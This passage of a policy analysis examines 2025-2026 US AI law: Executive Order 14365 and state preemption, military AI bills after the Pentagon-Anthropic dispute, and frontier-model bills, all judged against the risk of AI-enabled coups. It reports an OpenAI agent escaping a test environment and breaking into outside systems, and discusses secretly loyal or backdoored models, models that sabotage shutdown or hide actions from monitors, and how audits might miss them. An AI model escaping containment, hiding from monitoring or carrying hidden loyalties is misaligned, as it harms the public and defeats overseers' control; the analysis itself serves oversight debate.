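In early December, Scalise said that preemption would not be in the bill and that leaders would look for another place to put it. The NDAA became law later that month without it. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes both of the year's exclusions as bipartisan decisions. The December exclusion is weaker evidence of bipartisan opposition than the July vote, since no senator had to take a public position. But it does show a limit to using the NDAA to get around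 ordinary obstacles. Leaders can attach a small measure that few people oppose, but one that splits the majority party can endanger a bill that Congress has to pass.

### What Executive Order 14365 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress adopts one, sets federal agencies to work against state laws:

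- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that force models to alter truthful outputs or may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on that list were to lose access to certain leftover BEAD funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
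- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The broadband condition resembles the one the Senate struck in July. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) puts the leftover funds at about $21 billion, or roughly half the program. A state that lost its share could argue in court that Congress decides the conditions on federal grants and had just declined to add this one.

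The order targets the kinds of state law that several coup safeguards would require. A state law that made developers publish whose instructions their models follow would compel disclosure, so it could easily be put on the commerce secretary's list. A ban on secret loyalties would be harder to attack as a law against truthful output, since it forbids a kind of deception. The order also bars the White House advisers from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own purchase and use of AI, so a state might be able to keep a rule that its police may buy only audited models. But these exceptions apply only to the draft for Congress, and the task force does not have to follow them when it chooses whom to sue.

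If a state passed a law to expose AI that secretly served the president, his own attorney general would decide whether to challenge it.

### What the order cannot do without Congress

The order does not cancel any state law, as the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14365* points out. Each state law stays in force until a court blocks it. Preemption requires a federal statute or a valid agency regulation issued under one. Congress passed acts that displaced state law when the government wanted uniform rules for airlines and car emissions. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts those acts with the order, which relies on lawsuits and presidential direction alone.

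The task force's arguments may not succeed in court. It can claim that a state law conflicts with federal law, but there is no general federal AI statute. It can also claim that the state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The FTC's theory requires a court to accept that a state deceives consumers when it makes a developer correct for bias.

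### What it had achieved by December 2026

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, but it had filed no lawsuits by early March. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI later went to court against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order names. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, but Polis, a Democrat, had pressed for a milder law himself.

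The FTC missed its March deadline and on July 1 asked for comments on a proposed statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

In August, the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota law that bars services from letting users create fake nude images of real people. The department argued that the law covers conduct that federal law allows, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that, as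 of August 20, a judge was still considering whether to suspend the law.

Informal pressure has sometimes worked faster. Legislators in Utah, a Republican state, were considering a bill modeled on the New York and California laws for developers of the most powerful models. Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the White House sent them a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed," and the bill stalled. The speaker of Florida's House also cited Trump's position when his chamber refused to advance an AI bill that the state's Republican governor wanted.

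Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few people. State legislators, some of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and Illinois passed requirements for frontier developers almost unanimously. The White House sent Congress a framework for a preemption law on March 20, but Congress had not enacted such a law by the end of November.

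## January to December 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the military AI bills

Because the states cannot regulate the Pentagon, limits on military AI have to come from the federal government. In 2026, senators introduced at least five bills to set such limits, after the Pentagon had a dispute with a supplier that tried to set its own limits. In June, a Senate committee added a version of these limits to the defense bill for fiscal 2027.

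### The dispute over "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that rule, a company cannot forbid any military use of its AI that the law allows. In a speech that month, Hegseth asked for models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications," according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

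Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for two purposes, fully autonomous targeting and spying on Americans. Responsible Statecraft reports that in March the Pentagon cut the company off from government contracts and labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The two sides were still fighting in court in early June. By then Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had agreed that the Pentagon could use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes.

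There is a good case for the Pentagon's position. Voters can hold a government responsible for how it uses force, but they cannot vote out a company's management. If a supplier had a veto over the army's AI, an executive there who was plotting a coup could also abuse that veto.

An AI supplier is one of the few parties outside the chain of command that can withhold something a coup plotter needs. Anthropic's refusal was a weak check because the Pentagon could turn to at least four other companies. That left the law as the only limit, and the Federation of American Scientists considers the phrase "all lawful purposes" nebulous, according to Responsible Statecraft.

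The rule that suppliers must allow any lawful use has one advantage for legislators, because Congress can narrow every contract at once by outlawing a use. A ban on AI surveillance of Americans would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, and no supplier would have to risk its business to defend it.

President Trump wanted the military to adopt AI faster. In an executive order signed in early June, he declared that AI should be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats." In a memorandum that month, he gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the end of September at the latest, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The military had already used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

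Some senior officials were more cautious. NOTUS reports that Vice President JD Vance urged Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that people must be confident AI will deliver violence only where they intend it. Both worried about machines that replace or misread a commander, which is a different problem from a commander who intends something illegal.

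### Slotkin's three limits

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first of the bills, S. 4113, on March 17. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* begins with a sense of Congress that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively. It then forbids the Defense Department to use AI in three ways:

- to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis," wherever the data came from;
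- to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision."

The bill's limits on surveillance and lethal force largely overlap with Anthropic's two exceptions. In a press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) described the bill as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization." The bill's text is weaker, because it uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, which lets weapons choose their own targets. But the bill holds other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive's version of January 25, 2023, so the rewrite that Trump ordered would not loosen the rules for those uses.

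The secretary of defense could waive the limit on lethal force, though not the other two. He would have to do it personally, for one weapon system and no more than a year at a time. He would also have to certify to the defense committees that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent." Within five days he would have to send Congress the certificate, his reasons, the test results, and the area and period of intended use.

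The comparison with human operators is a demanding test for weapons that malfunction, but it does not prevent a coup plotter from misusing one that works. If a rebellious general ordered a drone to kill his opponents and it killed exactly those people, it would be working correctly.

### Gillibrand's approvals and Schiff's accountable commander

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is longer and in most respects stricter. It would forbid the department to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships. To use any other fully autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution of approval, according to Responsible Statecraft. Members of Congress, whom the president cannot dismiss, would therefore have a say in which autonomous weapons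 the military has, but not in how it uses the ones they approve.

The bill would still allow semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that strikes a building an officer has selected. Before the first deployment of AI for a "high-consequence" use, such as lethal targeting support or some cyber operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs detailed enough for an investigation. That official would have to be at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice, including the names or positions of the people accountable for the system. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them within 48 hours after the deployment.

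Under the bill's domestic limits, the department could not use AI to map the habits, contacts or movements of an American in the United States, give that person a threat score, or keep a watchlist or dossier. An exception covers force protection and counterintelligence, if the department is using the AI to look for a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to its people or property. A commander who wanted to track opposition leaders would probably claim that they were inciting attacks on his troops. He would need some evidence, but the bill does not require him to show it to a judge first.

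Gillibrand's bill also bears on secret loyalties. Suppliers of the most capable models would have to report any poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report a backdoor or previously undisclosed deceptive behavior, and the department would then have seven days to tell Congress. A company that found a rogue engineer's backdoor would have to disclose it. A chief executive who had planted the backdoor himself would break the rule by staying silent, but he might be the only person who knew about it.

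Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on June 8. The bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each use of force in which AI helps to choose or attack targets. This commander, the highest-ranking commissioned officer in command of the weapon, would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control." An officer could cite those words when refusing an illegal order from the president, but they would also confirm the control of an officer who was himself plotting a coup.

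Schiff's bill would put into law both the directive's review by three senior officials and its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But the department would have to keep records on even the exempt weapons, covering the target data, the system's decision logic, the operators' actions and the name of the accountable commander.

The most useful clause against a coup forbids the department to use AI "in any manner that violates the Constitution of the United States" or federal law. This resembles a duty on AI agents to obey the law, but it binds the department and does not require the AI system to refuse anything. Schiff would also forbid using military AI to infer anyone's political identity, or to track the location of anyone in the United States without a court order or other legal authority. The limit on tracking is more relevant to a coup, because plotters would already know legislators'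 parties but might well need AI to find those in hiding.

### The bills compared

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced S. 4707, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on the same day that Schiff introduced his bill. Its official title lists "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems" as the bill's first purpose. In their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) call human oversight a foundation for adopting AI confidently rather than a brake on adoption.

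The table compares four of the bills. The entries for Coons and Reed come from their summary.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Schiff | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lethal force** | Autonomous weapons need "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | No autonomous weapons beyond a short list | A named commander controls each use; three officials review autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" human judgment; operators can switch systems off |
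| **Surveillance at home** | Needs an individual legal basis | No AI tracking, scoring or watchlists of Americans, with exceptions | Tracking location needs a court order or other legal authority | No warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting |
| **Nuclear weapons** | AI may not carry out a launch | AI may not carry out a launch or select targets | People stay in every critical step | AI may not decide to launch |
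| **Waivers and exceptions** | Secretary can waive the lethal-force limit for a year at a time | Congress must approve other autonomous weapons | No senior review for semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive ones | Manual override no longer required once a system is reliable enough |
| **Records** | File on each waiver goes to Congress | Logs fit for an investigation; notice to Congress | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions, commander's name | Yearly reports to Congress through 2037 |
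| **Sponsors at introduction** | One Democrat | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats |

A fifth bill came from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, also Democrats. It matters mainly because the Senate committee later used much of it.

Coons and Reed would let the department drop the manual override from a system once it is about as reliable as a crewed one. This is reasonable for avoiding strikes on the wrong target, but it is a mistake for preventing a coup, because a reliable weapon is the kind that a loyal operator might need to switch off.

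### Does "prohibit" mean prohibit?

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automated warfare, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. He pointed out that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who favors military AI, approve AI for lethal targeting support. He also thought Slotkin's bill could be meaningless because it doesn't define the word "appropriate". He asked what penalty anyone would face for breaking such laws, and Slotkin's bill sets none.

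Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association disagreed, calling the exceptions "very strict" because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation for using them. But he conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

They are both partly right, because the limits differ in who can lift them. Slotkin's limit on lethal force is a procedure, since the secretary can waive it by certifying that he has good reasons. Her limits on surveillance and nuclear launches have no waiver. Gillibrand's rule on autonomous weapons comes closest to a prohibition that the executive branch cannot lift, because any exception not listed in the bill would require a vote in both chambers. González's complaint about Michael applies more strongly to the bill by Coons and Reed. Their summary assigns the reviews before development and before use to the under secretary for research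 and engineering, Michael's position, while the directive divides each decision among three officials.

If the secretary had to explain to Congress within five days why a waiver allowing less human supervision of a weapon was needed, a hostile committee could question him before anyone used the weapon. But the committee could not stop him without new legislation, and the notice would do little to deter a president who planned to use the weapon within the week.

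### How the text entered the defense bill

In early June, before the Senate Armed Services Committee met to finish its draft of the defense bill, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her limits to be in the base text. She took this as a sign that the parties agreed, since a controversial provision "wouldn't have made it in there."

The text the committee adopted owed more to Coons and Reed. Reed was the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted their language into the base text, along with large parts of Kelly and Subramanyam's bill. The committee finished the draft on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill, and approved it 18 to nine.

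None of the four bills in the table had a Republican sponsor when introduced, so no one could have predicted the agreement by counting cosponsors. The Republicans' acceptance is evidence of support in both parties, but it is weaker than a recorded vote on the AI clauses would be, because the 18–9 vote was on a whole bill that would authorize about $1.14 trillion for defense.

The committee's text would do more than repeat the directive. By Liang's account, it would require systems to:

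- let operators supervise them, intervene and end an operation;
- have fail-safes that return control to people;
- supply operators with adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic;
- comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy.

It would also write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the binding rule that Lieu, Markey and their colleagues sought in 2023.

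The text no longer has some of the stricter provisions. It omits the ban Gillibrand wanted on AI selecting nuclear targets, and Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The testing rules may also be hard to carry out because they rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

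Republicans may have found the text easy to accept because it would change little in the Pentagon's plans. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI. Like the nuclear provision of 2024, it would mostly restate existing policy and leave the president's authority unchanged.

However, the Senate bill also provides for a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose responsibilities would include using autonomous weapons in operations as well as training and doctrine. A single command may well be more efficient than several, but it would put a large share of the military's autonomous weapons under one general. Forethought's caps on each commander's force are meant to prevent that concentration.

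### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 12. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI provisions. One would set up a program to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The other would speed up the approval and deployment of AI models on the department's computer systems. Neither would limit the use of AI in weapons or surveillance.

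The incident program resembles the Senate's repository, so some form of incident reporting is probably the AI provision most likely to survive the negotiations. It might help expose a secret loyalty that a developer built into its models, if testers reported strange behavior in one model and investigators then found the same behavior in others. It would be less useful against orders a president gives openly, because an AI system that obeys them has not malfunctioned.

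*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favorable to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. Field also sees the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon. Some lawmakers thought that year that it had fired top military leaders for political reasons. The firings matter for human control of AI because a rule that leaves decisions to commanders protects the public only if commanders can refuse an illegal order without losing their jobs.

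The full House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

### Iran and the year-end negotiations

The bill stalled in the Senate before debate on it could begin. On July 14, a motion to end debate on whether to take it up received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Democrats voted against the motion, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The vote is therefore very weak evidence about support for the AI clauses, which Democrats had written.

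The Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Because the full Senate has never voted on the AI text, the negotiators can drop it without overturning a Senate vote. If Congress does not enact a defense bill by January 3, 2027, both versions expire. Reed, whose party won the Senate in November, is in line to chair the committee that would write the next bill.

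In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in the final text. By December, party leaders were considering combining the defense bill with a funding bill so that both would pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Existing funding runs out after December 11. In the funding talks, Democrats were pressing for a ban on spending federal money on offensive operations against Iran, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Combining the bills would give Congress a second reason to pass the AI clauses, but a dispute over Iran could then delay them again.

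On December 4, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the negotiators might release the final text within days. It is not yet known which AI clauses they have kept. Eastland reported agreement on only one AI subject, exports. The leaders involved had approved three measures to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The military AI clauses could be removed, as an earlier export measure was. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defense bill. According to Eastland, the administration typically lobbies for its last changes while the two chambers reconcile their versions. The administration wants no limits beyond existing law, so it has an obvious reason to lobby against the military AI clauses at that stage.

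### A general who uses AI forces at home

Suppose the Senate committee's text becomes law unchanged. A president has lost an election, and the general in charge of the new autonomous systems command is on his side. The general sends armed drones to surround the Capitol and unarmed robots to block its doors. He also uses a military AI system to locate members of Congress on their way to certify the result.

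The surveillance clause would hinder the general most. Coons and Reed describe their version as a ban on "warrantless" tracking and targeting of people in the United States. If the committee kept that rule, the general would need a warrant for each legislator from a judge outside his chain of command. The clause would make an AI version of the South Korean order to trace party leaders plainly illegal. Slotkin's phrase, "legal basis," would be easier to get around, because the president's lawyers could write a memo calling the legislators insurrectionists.

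The ban would not require the AI system to check for a warrant before searching, so it would still depend on people to enforce it. An analyst who knew the law could refuse to run the search, much as Korean military lawyers objected to the seizure of the election commission's servers. But if AI had replaced the analysts, the general could run the search himself.

The rules on lethal force would hardly affect the general. He would exercise human judgment over the drones himself and bear the "ultimate human responsibility" that the text requires. The fail-safes and controls would help if he needed many operators and some of them used the controls to call off their drones. But the text, as Liang describes it, does not set a minimum number of operators or protect operators who refuse. The unarmed robots at the doors might not count as weapons.

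The review before deployment would come too early to stop a general who was ready to surround Congress. Officials might have approved the drones years before, and he would not wait for a second review.

If the coup failed, prosecutors could use the records of target selection to show who had selected the Capitol as a target and when. A junior officer who foresaw this might hesitate. But the new government would control the records if the coup succeeded, and nothing in Liang's account suggests that the system would alert Congress or a court while the drones were in the air.

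The committee's list of laws that the weapons must comply with includes international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy, but not the Constitution or federal statutes. The law of armed conflict was written for wars and might not apply to soldiers who block a legislature before any fighting has begun. The department can rewrite its own policy, and military leaders approve the rules of engagement. Schiff's bill would fix the omission by forbidding any use of military AI that violates the Constitution or federal law. Adding the Constitution and federal law to the committee's list would take one line and would not prevent any lawful operation.

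Even with that line, the law would apply only to the Defense Department. A president who distrusted the general could give the same job to armed federal police, and none of the four bills in the table would cover their drones and AI systems.

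## March to December 2026: frontier AI bills, emergency powers and state laws

The military AI bills would restrict only one customer, the Defense Department. Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, apply to the product, so they could protect the army, the tax office and the police together. Three states had passed such laws by December 2026, and members of Congress had proposed several more. Some of the federal proposals would let officials halt a model. Officials could use that authority to stop a chief executive from seizing power with his company's AI, but a president could also use it against a company that refused to help him.

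### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In these frameworks, companies describe their own methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 and that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it.

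California's law could help expose exclusive access to AI models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A chief executive who kept a powerful hacking model for himself would break the law if he left its risks out of the summary.

A secret loyalty would be easier to hide under California's law, which counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a model helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that quietly slants its advice toward its owner does none of these. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework would have no reason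 to look for secret loyalties unless the framework mentioned them.

The condition about human oversight also excludes most coups, because a person would be overseeing the AI. For example, a chief executive might personally direct his AI to hack the army's robots.

An employee might still report him. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly protects those whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who was asked to plant a loyalty might not be covered. New York's act adds no whistleblower protections of its own. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

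### From the March framework to the FRONTIER Act

On March 20, a White House framework that followed from Executive Order 14365 asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had until then dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. He sees a remarkable shift in its approach after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

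In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Two more members from each party joined them. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that these could include all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

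In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members introduced two bills that would let the government halt a dangerous model. The June draft had no section on that power.

One of them was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the same six sponsors. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties that increase with a company's size:

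- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it, including its intended use and any risk assessments.
- Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, must also let a licensed outside organization judge whether their safeguards are adequate. It reports at least every six months and covers models the company uses only internally.

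The last two groups must also exceed revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion.

### Would the audits find a loyalty?

The bill would entitle auditors to the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need, which is much better access than most outside testers have now. It could include the kind of training data that the successful teams had in Anthropic's 2025 exercise.

However, the bill would direct the auditors to look for catastrophic risks, which it defines much as California does. An auditor might search for a loyalty in a model that flew armed drones, since they could kill more than 50 people without human oversight. But the definition would not cover a loyalty that made a model omit evidence against the president from intelligence summaries.

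Developers would also have to report any unauthorized change to a model's weights within 72 hours. This requirement would cover a backdoor added by a rogue engineer, but not one that the chief executive had authorized.

The June draft had a section to protect whistleblowers, but the July bill has none. If Congress passed the bill without the separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an engineer who knew about a loyalty would gain no new protection.

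Another weakness is the auditors' limited independence from the government. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license the outside organizations and could revoke their licenses. An organization that found an AI system loyal to the president would report it to a presidential appointee. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the organizations were independent of the AI industry, but the bill does not require it to assess their independence from the White House.

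### How the government could suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary use a two-stage process to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

The secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, must hold the hearing and decide the matter within 30 days. During this stage, courts can hear only claims that the law or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional.

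The secretary can go on longer only by issuing a final order with written facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Once it is issued, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set aside an order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

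The order would cover the chief executive's internal use of an unreleased model to hack the army's robots, and it would bind anyone who knew about the order and kept helping him. An engineer with doubts would have a strong reason to stop work. But the secretary would first have to find out about the plot, either from the company's quarterly summary or from an outside organization, which must refer an imminent danger within 72 hours. The secretary would then have to show that the plot meets the definition. The July bill makes this easier than the June draft did by adding cyber weapons to the weapons a model must not help to make. Even so, the secretary would need to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and a quick, bloodless coup might cause neither.

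The same power could help a coup. Suppose a company's model refuses to help the White House track opposition legislators. On September 25, 2028, a loyal secretary declares that the model is about to escape its developer's control and suspends it without notice. The order could last until November 9, two days after the presidential election. Campaigns, newspapers and election offices that relied on the model would lose access. The bill also allows restrictions on use by "particular persons or categories of persons," so the secretary could instead cut off only the opposition's campaign.

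The company's hearing would be before the secretary who had issued the order, or someone the secretary had picked. A court probably couldn't hear a claim that the order was retaliation until there was a final order. The notice to Congress might embarrass the secretary, and the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but neither would restore the model before the vote. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would fix much of this. It would do little to hinder the response to a real emergency, because the order could stay in force while the judge considered it.

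### Preemption and Trahan's rewrite

July's FRONTIER Act would still have overridden much of the three state laws. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, have them audited by outsiders, or report incidents. This bar had no end date, whereas the June draft would have limited state laws for three years. States could still have passed laws to protect children, general laws that did not target developers, and rules for their own purchases of AI.

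A state could probably still have made it a crime to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because the bill did not mention such bans. It is less clear whether a state could have required audits for secret loyalties. A court might have upheld an audit requirement meant to catch slanted election advice but struck down one meant to protect people from disloyal drones, because a drone attack could be a catastrophe as the bill defined it.

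In return, state attorneys general could have asked to receive the incident and audit reports, and could have sued companies that broke the federal rules. They do not answer to the president, so this would have been a useful check. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have had to pause until the federal one ended. A president who wanted to protect a company could have had the US attorney general file a weak case and let it drag on.

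The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In November, Trahan rewrote it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Those audits might catch a loyalty that one generation of models had planted in the next.

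Stricter state laws would therefore remain in force, and states could add to them. On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A state with its own emergency powers could act against a company that the president was protecting.

Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. In June he and Trahan argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a federal minimum that states can exceed would not give companies one set of rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan is still talking to him but that his name is not on the revised bill. The change that would do most to preserve the states' role has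 so far left the once bipartisan bill with no Republican sponsor.

### The kill switch and the superintelligence ban

The other bill of July 23 was the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the nuclear launch bill, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, disable particular functions or shut a model down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Homeland Security secretary could order companies to use these controls after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require a company to reduce a model's computing power. The government could not operate the controls itself, but it could send inspectors to check that the company had obeyed.

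The secretary could act only after a "covered incident." These incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

Some of these triggers would apply to a secret loyalty. A backdoor planted by a foreign spy would meet the trigger for goals the developer never intended. A loyalty planted by the chief executive would not, but the secretary could still act if the model hid its activity from monitoring systems. A model that openly obeyed an illegal order from the president would not meet any of the triggers.

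The bill would do nothing about exclusive access, because it applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model that a chief executive kept to himself would be exempt. He could also use the shutdown switch that the bill requires to disable government offices that depended on his company's public model. Requiring several people to approve any shutdown that no official had ordered would reduce that danger.

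A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for developing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The bill's definition of superintelligence mentions overthrowing the government, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

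If everyone obeyed the ban, nobody could have exclusive access to such a system. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and a prosecutor could hardly run a real test to prove that a model was able to overthrow the government. The criminal penalty would be harder for a president to abuse than an emergency order, because a jury would have to convict, but his attorney general could still frighten a company by opening an investigation.

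### The Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline

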